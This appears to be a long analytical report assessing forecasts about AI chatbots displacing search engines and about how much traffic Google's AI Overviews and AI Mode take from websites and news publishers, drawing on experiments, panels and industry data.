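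These figures instead suggest that search engine use has fallen. If AI tools' 45 billion monthly sessions are 56% of search engine use, search engines had about 80 billion, and the combined total was 125 billion. That total had grown by 26% since 2023, so it was about 99 billion then. Search engine use could have stayed level only if AI tools already had 19 billion sessions a month in 2023, when ChatGPT had around 100 million monthly users, each of whom would have had to open it about six times a day. If AI tools had 5 billion sessions a month in 2023, search engine visits have since fallen by about 15%.

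This is the best evidence for Gartner's forecast in any of the data, but it is flawed. Graphite's *Five Percent* explains that the company counted both website visits and phone sessions for AI tools, but only website visits for search engines. People who moved from Google's website to its phone app would therefore look as if they had stopped searching. A visit can also include any number of searches.

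By November 2026, it had become harder to compare AI use with search. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) describes an updated AI usage report that put the total at 76 billion sessions a month. The report stopped comparing AI used for search with search engines, on the grounds that the comparison was no longer reliable.

*Beyond Search* (Firullo, 2026) followed individuals, using 2022 to 2024 browsing records from the measurement company Comscore for people who had used chatbots for at least three weeks. It found no evidence that they visited search engines less after taking up chatbots, and they went to more websites than before. The records end before the biggest growth in AI use, but more recent figures also suggest that people use chatbots in addition to search engines. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still used Google,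 according to *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026). In Fractl's survey of 1,004 US consumers, 70% said they used AI tools more than a year earlier, but only 17% said they used search engines less.

The 95% overlap rules out a mass departure from Google, which would be the simplest way for it to lose a quarter of its searches. Google could still lose searches, because someone who keeps using it can take a fifth of their questions to ChatGPT.

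### What Apple did

Antin thought a decision by Apple would be the quickest way to reach a 25% fall, and for a while in 2025 such a decision looked possible. On 7 May, Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that searches in Safari, Apple's browser, had fallen in April for the first time. He attributed the fall to people using AI, and said Apple was considering adding AI search services to the browser. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% that day. Google responded that total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

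Both could be true. A person who stops searching in Safari may have moved to ChatGPT, or may have opened Google's own app on the same iPhone. Apple also had a reason to stress competition from AI, because the court was deciding what to do about Google's payments to Apple. Cue's evidence, a dip in one browser in one month, was an early sign in the direction Gartner predicted but far short of a 25% fall in all searches.

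Google was still the default search engine on Apple's devices in early 2026, according to Anicca, although Antin had imagined that Apple might drop it. Apple's move into AI strengthened its ties with Google, as the two companies announced a deal over Gemini, Google's AI model, in January 2026.

### Which measure comes closest

Gartner predicted the number of searches on search engines, and Google's own count is the closest measure of that. It covers phones and computers in all countries, and it counts searches rather than visits. It leaves out Google's competitors, but Google has 90% of the market. If Google's searches didn't fall, the total would fall by only 10% even if every other search engine disappeared.

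The remaining problem is that Google's total includes AI Mode. In July 2026 Pichai spoke of "one seamless search experience across AI Overviews and AI Mode", so Google is unlikely to separate them. Outside estimates give a rough idea of how much it matters what Google counts. AI Mode had 6.8% of the searches in Similarweb's data in October 2026, and SparkToro estimated that about 16% of Google's results pages showed an AI Overview at the end of 2025. The table applies those shares to Google's total, first assuming that the total hasn't changed since the forecast and then that it has grown by 10%.

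| Searches that count as "traditional" | Change if Google's total is flat | Change if Google's total is up 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All Google searches | 0% | +10% |
| All except AI Mode | −7% | +3% |
| All except AI Mode and pages with an AI Overview | −22% | −14% |

Gartner's forecast would be nearly right on the broadest definition of AI search, which includes Google searches that show AI Overviews, and it could be exactly right if AI Overviews have become more common since 2025. But Antin expected people to take their questions to a different product, and someone who sees an AI Overview has typed a question into Google and got the usual results underneath. Excluding AI Mode from traditional search is more reasonable, because Antin counted Perplexity as a replacement for traditional search and AI Mode does much the same job.

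The most generous fair reading gives a fall of about 7%, but more likely there was no fall. Gartner's forecast would be more accurate than a prediction of no change only if search volume fell by more than 12.5%. It meets that test for US desktop users in October 2025, measured from the election-year peak, but not for search as a whole on the evidence so far. Gartner was right that AI tools would become a very common way to get answers, but it wrongly assumed that most of those answers would replace searches and that a new entrant would succeed before Google adapted.

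### The separate forecast for 2028

Two months earlier, on 14 December 2023, Gartner (2023) had predicted that brands' organic search traffic, meaning visits to their websites from unpaid search results, would fall by 50% or more by 2028 as people took up "generative AI-powered search". Gartner expected AI both inside and outside search engines to cause the fall. The deadline for this forecast has not yet passed.

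It could therefore come true even if people search more than ever, whereas Gartner's February forecast depended on people using search engines less. For example, if Google's searches grow by 10% and a brand keeps its share of clicks, its organic traffic halves when unpaid clicks per search fall by about 55%.

Gartner published little evidence. In August 2023 it surveyed 299 consumers, of whom 79% expected to use AI-enhanced search within a year and 70% had at least some trust in its results. If the sample was representative, the first figure is accurate to within about five percentage points. But hardly anyone had used AI-enhanced search yet, and the published survey figures covered only expected use and trust, not whether people would click less. They give no basis for the specific figure of 50%.

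Gartner again left the starting point undefined, and "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year. The predicted mechanism has proved much more accurate than the one in the February forecast, since Google has put AI answers at the top of its results and publishers have reported falling search referrals. Whether brands lose half their organic traffic depends on how many clicks those answers take away.

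## Forecasts of how many clicks AI answers would take from websites

Gartner never showed how it derived its forecast that AI answers would cut visits by 50%. In 2023, while Google was still testing AI answers on volunteers, others estimated how many readers each website would keep, based on which sites appeared in the test version. Google claimed the opposite, that links inside its AI answers would attract more clicks. Outsiders had little data to check either claim until 2025, and the first randomised experiments came in 2026.

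### Turning a page layout into lost clicks

In 2023, the US magazine *The Atlantic* got about 40% of its web traffic from Google searches. A task force at the magazine modelled what would happen if Google built AI into search. The task force found that an AI answer would probably fully satisfy the searcher 75% of the time, and the magazine would lose the visit, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Media Nation's *Why Google's AI search tool could harm news publishers*.

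This means The Atlantic would lose three-quarters of its Google visits, or 30% of all its visits, if everyone who gets a full answer stops there. But some people click to check a claim, or because they wanted to read the article in the first place.

Search Engine Land's *How Google SGE will impact your traffic* describes a test by Agile SEO, a marketing agency. The agency took 23 client websites, all belonging to technology companies, and chose the 1,242 search terms that mattered most to them, which brought in 628,000 visits a month. It then ran the terms in SGE, Google's test version of AI search, and recorded whether the client's page appeared in the "carousel", a row of linked pages beside the AI answer. SGE produced an AI answer for 92% of the terms. For 64% of them, the client's page was missing from the carousel.

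To convert this into visits, Agile needed the click rate for each place in the carousel, which nobody outside Google knew. Its optimistic guess was that a place in the carousel would get about as many clicks as the same rank in ordinary results, and its pessimistic guess was half as many. It also assumed that a page outside the carousel would get no visits, even if it ranked first in the ordinary results underneath, though it admitted that some people would scroll down.

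SGE's results changed between checks, so Agile also used two versions of each page's rank. The optimistic version was the page's best rank in any check. In the pessimistic version, Agile counted a page as absent if it was missing from even one check.

Suppose 1,000 people a month search for a term and 10% of them normally click on a page, giving it 100 visits. The page appears in the carousel in two of three checks. With the optimistic rank and click rate, it keeps all 100 visits. With the optimistic rank and the pessimistic click rate, it gets 50. With the pessimistic rank, it gets none at either click rate.

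Across all 23 sites, the forecast ranged from an 18% loss in the best case to a 64% loss in the worst, with losses of 38% to 54% in between. Forecasts for individual sites ranged from a 219% gain to a 95% loss.

The worst case was probably too pessimistic because it assumed that a page missing from the carousel would get no visits. When Agile tracked 89 terms without making any changes, 21% of the pages entered the carousel within a week. Pages were clearly coming and going, so a single absence was weak evidence for that assumption. Agile also had a service to sell, and it described three "recovery" projects, including one in which a client's best-case forecast went from a 79% loss to a 97% gain.

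In *The 3 Main Types of Google SGE Snapshots*, the search consultant Aleyda Solis sorted the AI answers into three types by how they overlapped with the ordinary results, and gave each type a level of risk rather than a percentage. She also argued that Google had a commercial incentive to keep sending people to sites where they could buy or book something.

### What Google said would happen

When AI Overviews launched in May 2024, Reid claimed that links inside them got more clicks than the same pages got as ordinary listings. She was describing Google's test results, but publishers could only read her claim as a forecast of what would happen to them.

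The claim can be true even if total clicks fall. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews, clicks and traffic impact* explained that an overview has fewer prominent links than a page of ten results, so people who click have fewer places to go. Suppose 100 searches used to produce 60 clicks across ten links, an average of six per link. If an overview reduces the total to 30 clicks but most go to its three links, each of those links could get eight or nine.

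Google also said that the clicks were better. On 30 May 2024, Reid wrote that people who clicked through from AI Overviews were more likely to stay on the page. In August 2025, she wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that Google sent billions of clicks to the web every day. She added that total unpaid clicks from Google were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that "quality clicks", where the person doesn't quickly go back to Google, had risen slightly. Pixel Envy, which reprinted her main paragraph in *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*, complained that she didn't explain what "relatively stable" meant.

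By April 2026, Reid was telling Bloomberg that AI mostly cut "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, takes one fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. This was a more modest claim than the one at the launch, because Reid now conceded that overviews remove some clicks and said only that publishers lose little as a result.

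### Hiding AI Overviews from real users

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested how many clicks overviews take from websites by removing the overviews for some users but not others. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All of them used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only desktop browser. Each person installed an extension that recorded their browsing for up to two weeks and randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

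The extension changed nothing for 396 people. For another 374, it deleted every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. At the end, over 95% of the people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure whether they had.

The extension could detect when Google had tried to show an overview even if the extension then hid it, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search in both groups. PPC Land reports that in the researchers' June 2026 revision, Google produced an overview for about 41% of 68,089 searches.

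| Searches that triggered an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click to an outside website | 73% | 54% |

Overviews cut clicks by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. On the other searches, where the extension had nothing to hide, the two groups clicked at almost the same rate, 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search in the April draft. If one group had been keener on clicking, the difference would have shown up there too. Radsch (2026), who discussed the paper with the researchers at a seminar, writes in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that they also switched the groups and saw the effect reverse.

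Nearly all of the loss came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. With the overview at the top, people clicked 0.32 times per search, compared with 0.60 times when it was hidden. Hiding overviews that were further down made no difference. However, Google chooses where to put each overview, so the searches may have differed in other ways.

The effect also depended on the kind of search, so Solis was right to treat some AI answers as riskier than others. Informational searches, which made up 71% of the total, lost 0.26 clicks each on average. The researchers found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy, though they had fewer of these to study.

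### What the links inside an overview are worth

Agile had assumed that readers would click only on links in the AI answer, not on the ordinary listings. In the experiment, according to Radsch, links inside the overviews supplied about 7% of the clicks to outside sites on those searches, and the ordinary listings supplied most of the rest.

This also allows a rough test of Google's launch claim about these links. If 7% of the 0.37 clicks per search go to links inside the overview, those links share about 0.026 clicks. Most overviews cite at least three sources, so a typical link gets less than 0.01. With an overview at the top of the page, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, the second 0.04 and the third 0.02. Being cited could therefore bring more clicks than ranking near the bottom of the page, but not more than ranking near the top.

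Search Engine Land's *Not appearing in Google AI Overviews significantly harms webpages* describes a study with a similar pattern. On informational searches, overviews reduced visits to pages in the first two positions and increased visits to pages in positions three to ten. Lower-ranked pages that appeared in an overview got 1.1 times as many clicks as pages in search results without an overview. Google's claim therefore seems to be true of some pages, but total clicks fall because the most popular pages lose far more than the others gain.

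Some sites do better than the average. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a website owner who opted out of those features to see how many clicks disappeared, and who noticed a possible rise in clicks on the site's regular listings. One site is weak evidence about others, and the 21% is a share of all that site's clicks, while the 7% covers only searches with an overview.

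Google has given website owners data on AI clicks since 1 December 2026, but the results are mixed. Schwartz (2026) found in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* that some owners reported lower click-through rates than in normal search, while others reported the same or higher rates. Wilson-Beales compared sites over two periods and saw AI impressions rise on all of them, while click-through rates fell on most.

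### More searches, or better visits?

Overviews could still help publishers if they led people to search more. The experiment found no significant difference in the number of searches, but it wasn't precise enough to rule out a modest one. People who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, and people who didn't made about five fewer, with a margin of error from roughly 22 fewer to 12 more.

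Google says that people make over 10% more of the kinds of search that show overviews. For someone who makes 98 searches, that would mean about four extra, which is too few for this experiment to detect, and Google could well be right. But the extra searches wouldn't come close to replacing the lost clicks. At 0.37 clicks per search instead of 0.62, people would have to make 68% more of these searches for websites to get the same number of clicks.

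The claim about click quality held up less well. If overviews mostly removed short visits from people who wanted one quick fact, hiding overviews should have brought those visits back and lowered the average quality of visits. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, or how long they stayed. The first measure is close to Reid's definition of a quality click.

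People who saw overviews also rated Google no better than people who didn't, for overall satisfaction, quality of information or ease of finding things.

Results for the AI Mode group are harder to interpret because many people in it uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people using ordinary Google with overviews. The researchers counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, which makes its clicks per search higher than if they had counted each question separately.

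The experiment was also limited to desktop computers, and its paid volunteers were fairly active web users. Agarwal and Sen had planned for about 1,500 participants in their advance registration of the study, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), but fewer took part. The smaller sample is enough to measure a 40% fall in clicks, but it makes small effects, such as a change in clicks on adverts, easy to miss.

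### A second experiment

Stephanie Wang and four colleagues published another field experiment in August 2026, with 1,100 people who used Google in their everyday browsing. The researchers measured the share of searches that led to a click on an outside website. Removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised this share by 8.8 percentage points, and giving people only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points (summarised in Lazuk, 2026, *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*).

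The 8.8 points and Agarwal and Sen's 40% can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. Wang and colleagues averaged over all searches, including those with no overview. When Agarwal and Sen did the same in their April draft, 50% of searches led to an outside click without overviews and 40% with them. That gap of 10 points is close to the 8.8 that Wang and colleagues found separately.

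The studies agree less on AI Mode, where Agarwal and Sen found a drop of 10 points. Their way of counting conversations may explain part of the gap, as may the fact that people who disliked AI Mode dropped out. Wang and colleagues also found that people in the AI Mode group had fewer search sessions and that their use of competing search engines rose by 11.2 points. This result should worry Google, since the experiment forced people to use AI Mode, which most of its users currently choose.

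### Pew's panel

Before the experiments, the best-known evidence came from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew examined the 68,879 different Google searches that a browsing panel of 900 US adults made in March 2025 and found AI summaries on 18% of them. On pages with a summary, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits and a link inside the summary in 1%. On pages without one, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of those without.

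Pew's panel chose their own searches, and Google chose which ones got a summary, so the searches with and without summaries weren't alike. Summaries appeared for 8% of searches with one or two words and 53% of searches with ten or more. A person who types "facebook" wants to go to a website, whereas a person who types a long question may only want an answer. Some of the gap in click rates between searches with summaries (8%) and without them (15%) would therefore exist without AI. The follow-up paper *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used regression analysis, which can adjust for such differences, and still found that summaries were associated with fewer clicks.

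Pew also didn't see the results pages that people saw. It had the addresses they visited, and between 7 and 17 April it reran their searches and collected the results. It counted a click only if the next address a person visited matched a link on the new results page. If the results had changed since March, Pew could have mistaken a real click for someone leaving Google for an unrelated site. This may be one reason Pew's click rates are so much lower than those in the experiments.

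These problems make Pew's click rates of 15% and 8% doubtful, but the proportional drop between them is credible. It is 47%, not far from the 40% that Agarwal and Sen measured.

### Why the industry's figures run higher

Companies that sell search software or marketing advice have reported bigger losses of clicks. In 2025 Ahrefs, which makes a keyword tool, estimated that overviews cut clicks to the top-ranking page by 34.5%. It later raised the estimate to 58% after comparing click-through rates for 300,000 search terms in December 2023 and December 2025. The agency Seer Interactive found that unpaid click-through rates on searches with overviews fell 61% between June 2024 and September 2025, according to PPC Land.

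Both measured something narrower than all clicks from Google. Ahrefs looked at the page in first place, where overviews reduce clicks the most. In the experiment, an overview at the top of the page cut clicks on the first ordinary result by 48%, from 0.23 per search to 0.12. That drop is closer to Ahrefs's 58% than the 40% drop for all results is.

Both companies also compared two dates, and other things changed in between. In Seer Interactive's data, which covered over 3,100 search terms from 42 client organisations, click-through rates fell 61% on searches with overviews, but they also fell 41% on searches without them. Whatever caused the second decline probably affected searches with overviews as well. For every 100 clicks at the start, 39 remained on searches with overviews and 59 on searches without, so the overviews would account for a further fall of about a third (39 is 34% lower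 than 59). This is a crude difference-in-differences estimate, and the starting month was after the US launch, but it is close to the experimental result, unlike the 61% figure.

Seer said that searches where a client's page was cited consistently did better than those where it wasn't, "regardless of the causal direction", without claiming that the citations were the reason. Google may cite pages that people already like, in which case getting cited wouldn't necessarily raise a page's clicks.

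The biggest figure came from DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail. It told the CMA that click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That is the worst case, not the average. According to Digiday, the Professional Publishers Association, a UK trade body, told the same regulator that many of its members had seen falls of 10% to 25% in a year, even where their rankings were stable. Both organisations wanted the regulator to act against Google, so neither had a reason to understate the damage.

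Wikipedia's records suggest a much smaller effect on that one very large site, about 5% fewer search referrals (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*).

### What is left of Google's objections

Google dismissed the Pew study, saying it used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. In her August 2025 post, Reid also criticized other outside reports of large losses, saying they often relied on isolated examples or on traffic changes that happened before the AI features arrived.

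These are fair criticisms of much of the evidence that existed then, but the experiments address most of them. Random assignment gave both groups the same mix of searches, so the kind of search can't explain the difference between the groups. They also used Google during the same weeks, so earlier changes in traffic can't explain it either. The extension recorded the page each person saw.

Google could still object that paid volunteers on desktop computers search differently from other people. This objection matters less for the 40% figure than for the share of searches that show an overview, because that share depends on what people search for.

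Outsiders can't test Reid's claim that total clicks were "relatively stable", but it could be true. If overviews cut total clicks by about 7%, the estimate below for Pew's share of searches in March 2025, people would need to search about 8% more to cancel the loss. Google reports that searches have grown but not by how much. Total clicks would then be stable only because people were searching more, and each search would still send websites fewer clicks on average than before.

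### Why zero-click rates disagree

Writers often use the zero-click rate, the share of searches that end without a click, to measure the damage done by AI. Published rates vary so widely that writers can use them to support almost any argument. SparkToro's analysis of Similarweb data found that as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to an outside website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Semrush found a rate of 38% in October 2025 for search terms with AI Overviews, AdExchanger reported. Agarwal and Sen found a rate of 73% for searches with overviews and 60% for all searches by people using Google as usual.

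The definition can make a big difference. In this invented example, 100 searches lead to 45 clicks on unpaid links to outside websites, 5 on adverts, 10 on Google's own pages such as Maps, and 15 new searches. After the other 25 searches, the person does nothing more.

| What saves a search from counting as zero-click | Zero-click rate |
|---|---|
| An unpaid click to an outside website | 55% |
| The above, or a click on an advert | 50% |
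| The above, or a click on one of Google's own pages | 40% |
| The above, or another search | 25% |

The people in the example did the same things each time, and the rate still went from 25% to 55%.

The zero-click rate also depends on which searches a study covers. Similarweb found that the rate for news searches rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Semrush's rate for search terms with AI Overviews fell from over 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. AdExchanger suggested that people might be clicking more as they get used to AI answers. The set of terms with overviews also changes, so the rate may have fallen because Google began showing them for other kinds of search, where people were always more likely to click.

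None of these rates measures the effect of AI alone. When Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews, half of all searches still ended without an outside click, compared with 60% when overviews were in place. The overviews therefore accounted for about 10 percentage points. Even before overviews, people used Google's results page to check the weather, correct their spelling and find phone numbers.

### From one search to all searches

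To get from the 40% fall to the effect on all searches, multiply the clicks lost on each affected search by the share of searches affected:

Clicks lost per search = share with an overview × (clicks without it − clicks with it)

For the experiment, this is 0.41 × (0.62 − 0.37), or about 0.10, so overviews reduced clicks by about 10 per 100 searches. If all searches would otherwise average 62 clicks per 100, that is a loss of about a sixth.

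The estimated loss of clicks depends mostly on the share of searches that show an AI overview. In the table, only that share changes, and the loss per affected search stays the same.

| Searches | Share with an AI answer | Clicks lost per 100 searches | Fall in total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending searches, 2026 (Xu and colleagues) | 13.7% | 3 | 6% |
| Pew's panel, March 2025 | 18% | 5 | 7% |
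| Agarwal and Sen, early 2026 | 41% | 10 | 17% |
| Trending searches phrased as questions, 2026 (Xu and colleagues) | 64.7% | 16 | 26% |
| Agile's clients' search terms in SGE, 2023 | 92% | 23 | 37% |

The assumption that every search starts at 0.62 clicks makes little difference. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, the actual rate for searches without overviews was 0.63 in the group that used Google as usual. Using that rate for the other 59% of searches changes the loss from 16.5% to 16.4%.

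Their direct comparison of all searches gives a slightly larger loss of 19%, from an average of 0.64 clicks per search without overviews to 0.52 with them. Part of this comes from a small difference, probably due to chance, on searches that had no overview in either group. Among people who stayed the full two weeks, total clicks per person fell by about 15%, which takes account of any change in how often they searched. A sixth is a reasonable summary of the loss.

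AI Mode adds little to the loss of clicks so far. If 6.8% of searches take place there, and each replaced an ordinary search and led to 0.17 fewer clicks, websites would lose about one more click per 100 searches.

The total loss of clicks could rise as Google shows more overviews, but probably not in proportion. Search Engine Journal reported figures from the tracking company DemandSphere showing that the share of brand-name search terms with an overview jumped from 26% to 90% within four weeks in September 2026, then slipped to 82%. Many people who type a brand name want to visit its website, and Agarwal and Sen found no clear loss of clicks for that kind of search. Multiplying 90% by the average loss would therefore overstate the total.

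### How close the forecasts came

Agile's forecast applied only if Google launched SGE as tested, but AI Overviews appeared on far fewer searches. The agency's best case, an 18% loss, is close to the one-sixth loss that the experiment implies for search as a whole, and is more accurate than a forecast of no change. Its other three scenarios are less accurate than that, because the loss was less than half of what each predicted.

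Agile's clients depended on informational searches, however, so the average for all searches is a poor guide to their losses. If AI overviews appeared on their searches as often as Xu and colleagues found for questions, the loss would be about 26%. If Google had kept showing AI answers on 92% of the clients' terms, it would be about 37%, at the lower end of the agency's middle range. Agile's range was sensible because it underestimated clicks on ordinary listings and overestimated clicks on links in the AI answer, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

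The Atlantic's estimate was also right about the direction and cause of the change in traffic, but it counted each full answer as a lost visit. In the experiment, overviews reduced clicks by about 40%. If AI answers appeared on 75% of the searches that lead people to The Atlantic, and each reduced clicks by 40%, the magazine would lose 30% of its Google traffic and 12% of its total traffic. A literal reading of its model implies losses of 75% and 30%. Neither forecast gave a date, so their timing can't be judged.

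Google was wrong about the direction of the change in clicks for websites as a whole. Two experiments found that people click through to websites less often when Google shows them AI answers, and the one that examined the quality of the remaining visits found no improvement to make up for the lost clicks. Google's claim about links in AI Overviews may still hold for pages that would otherwise rank low, and the overviews may well lead people to search somewhat more.

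## Publishers' forecast that they would lose 20% to 40% of their Google traffic

On 14 December 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that publishers expected to lose between 20% and 40% of their Google traffic "if anything resembling recent iterations rolls out widely", according to the extract in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2023). The forecast was for the total number of readers Google sends, which publishers can see in their own records. That total also depends on how much people search and which sites they choose, whereas Agile and The Atlantic tried to estimate how many clicks an AI answer would take.

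### The condition

The "recent iterations" were versions of SGE, which Google was showing only to volunteers. Google said that the product was far from final and that it was prioritizing sending traffic to publishers. Nobody could check the forecast until Google showed AI answers to everyone.

The next morning, *A traffic-destroying nightmare before Christmas* (Peter, 2023), a newsletter for publishers, repeated the 20% to 40% forecast and Google's remark about the final shape, but left out the forecast's condition.

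The Journal also analysed Similarweb data and found that Google supplied almost 40% of publishers' traffic, as PYMNTS reported in *News Execs Wary of Google's AI Integration Impact on Web Traffic*. Losing 20% to 40% of that would reduce total visits by about 8% to 16%. The forecast had no date or starting point, and it wasn't clear whether "Google-generated traffic" included Google Discover, which turned out to matter a lot.

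Google met the condition only in part. The AI Overviews it launched in May 2024 looked much like SGE but appeared less often. SGE had produced an answer for 92% of the search terms Agile tried, whereas researchers estimated in mid-2025 that only about 20% of Google searches had an overview, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). By early 2026, overviews appeared on 41% of searches by people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. A fair test of the forecast therefore starts in May 2024 and allows the loss to grow as Google shows overviews more often.

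### The first year after launch

In August 2025 the forecast looked wrong. Chartbeat, whose software counts page views for thousands of news and media sites, had tracked 565 US and UK news sites from January 2019. Search supplied 15.52% of their traffic that month, 20.62% in March 2020 and 19.03% in July 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025), published on 15 August. Search Engine Roundtable called this the first study to support Google's claim that clicks were stable.

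Chartbeat's 19% is far below the Journal's 40%, probably because Chartbeat counts page views while Similarweb counts visits. A reader who arrives from Google and then opens three more articles adds one page view to search and three to "internal" traffic. Internal traffic is about 40% of the page views Chartbeat records. Without it, search's share would be about 32%.

The stable share included Discover, so it didn't show the fall in ordinary search. Chartbeat's data showed that Discover had become the main source of Google referrals, according to Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search*. Nieman Lab's *Google Discover is sending U.S. news publishers much more traffic* (2024) reported that some US publishers were already getting more readers from Discover than from search in September 2024. Ordinary search fell from 51% of news publishers'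 Google referrals in 2023 to 27% in the last quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Small publishers lost 60% of search traffic as AI reshapes the web*. If Google had sent the same total number of readers in both periods, 47% fewer would have come from search.

Search's share of traffic can also stay the same while page views from search fall. Suppose a site gets 1,000,000 page views a month, 190,000 of them from search. If the total drops to 800,000 and search to 152,000, search still supplies 19% of page views, even though it sends 20% fewer. Other sources were in fact shrinking. Social media's share of traffic to 700 US news sites dropped by a third between January 2023 and September 2024.

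Digital Content Next, a US trade body for online publishers, collected figures from its members comparing Google referrals over eight weeks in May and June 2025 with the same weeks a year earlier. Referrals to the median member were down 10%, with news sites down 7% and other sites down 14%. Digiday correctly describes this as a year-over-year decline, but Stacked Marketer's *Does AI hurt search traffic… or not?* mistakenly describes it as a fall "in just eight weeks".

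A 10% fall is modest, but it doesn't fit well with Reid's claim that Google's total clicks were "relatively stable". CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cites a slightly larger estimate from Similarweb, a 15% fall in worldwide search traffic in a year. It attributes the fall to AI search, though a total like this can't identify the cause.

A year after the launch, measured losses ranged from 7% to 15%, while the most optimistic publishers had expected to lose 20%. A forecast of a 20% fall would have been no more accurate than a forecast of no change when compared with the trade body's median.

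### The drop from late 2025

Five months later the forecast looked much more accurate. Google search referrals to more than 2,500 publisher sites fell 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and 38% in the US (Tobitt, 2026, *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*). These figures also came from Chartbeat, but they counted search visits separately from Discover visits, which fell 21% worldwide.

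In the same data, search referrals had fallen only 21% worldwide and 22% in the US since May 2023. The one-year fall was 33%, so referrals must have risen between May 2023 and November 2024. The table sets May 2023 at 100 and shows the November 2024 level implied by the two falls.

| Google search referrals | May 2023 | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 100 | 118 | 79 |
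| US only | 100 | 126 | 78 |

The 33% fall since November 2024 includes the end of a boom in news traffic, when large numbers of people went to news sites for results and explanations of the US presidential election. May 2023 was a quieter month, but it came before the ranking changes of September 2023, which also reduced some publishers' readership. The 21% fall since May 2023 is probably the better measure of how far publishers had dropped below an ordinary month.

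*Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026. The election was long over by then, so it can't explain this decline. Chartbeat described the decline as twice as steep as the previous year's, which must therefore have been about 20%. At those rates, 100 referrals in July 2024 became about 80 in July 2025 and 48 in July 2026, a fall of about 52% in the two years that began just after Google launched AI Overviews in the US.

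July 2026 is harder to compare with May 2023, because the samples differ and there is no published level for July 2025. If that level was between those of November 2024 (118) and November 2025 (79), a 40% fall would leave publishers at 47 to 71, a loss of 29% to 53% since May 2023.

Discover traffic was also falling faster, so it no longer made up for lost search traffic. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* that direct visits, internal traffic and "dark social" grew. Dark social is Chartbeat's name for visits with no record of their source, which often come through emails, apps and private messages.

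Chartbeat's quarterly figures, reported in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026), give a better idea of when the drop came. In North America, search supplied 21%, 20% and 21% of publishers' page views in the first three quarters of 2025, then 16% in the fourth, and 13%, 13% and 12% in the first three quarters of 2026. The August 2025 news that search was holding up was therefore correct at the time, but search's share fell the next quarter. Readers' habits seldom change that much in three months, so Google probably changed something, such as its rankings or the number of searches that show an overview. Chartbeat may also have changed how it sorts visits.

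Search's share fell over the year to the third quarter of 2026 in nine of the ten regions Chartbeat tracks. It fell from 19% to 13% in Northern Europe and from 53% to 33% in Central Asia. In Africa it rose from 41% to 46%, still below the 51% of early 2025.

Southern (2026) warned in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a smaller share doesn't by itself mean that search sent fewer readers. Total traffic might have grown. But Chartbeat says that total traffic in its network stayed steady. With a steady total, the North American drop from 21% to 12% means about 43% fewer page views from search, which is close to the 40% fall in referrals.

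### Large and small publishers

The averages hide big differences between publishers. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* gives Chartbeat's figures for roughly the two years to the start of 2026. These figures match the forecast most closely in timing, because they begin at about the time the Journal reported it.

| Publisher | Page views per day | Change in search referrals over two years |
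|---|---|---|
| Large | Over 100,000 | −22% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |

Large publishers' Google traffic fell 22%, near the bottom of the forecast range. Any forecast between 20% and 40% was therefore closer than a forecast of no change, though a 40% forecast was only slightly closer. Medium and small publishers lost more than 40%, the top of the Journal's range. The publishers who spoke to the Journal in 2023 were probably large, so their forecast may not have been meant for small sites.

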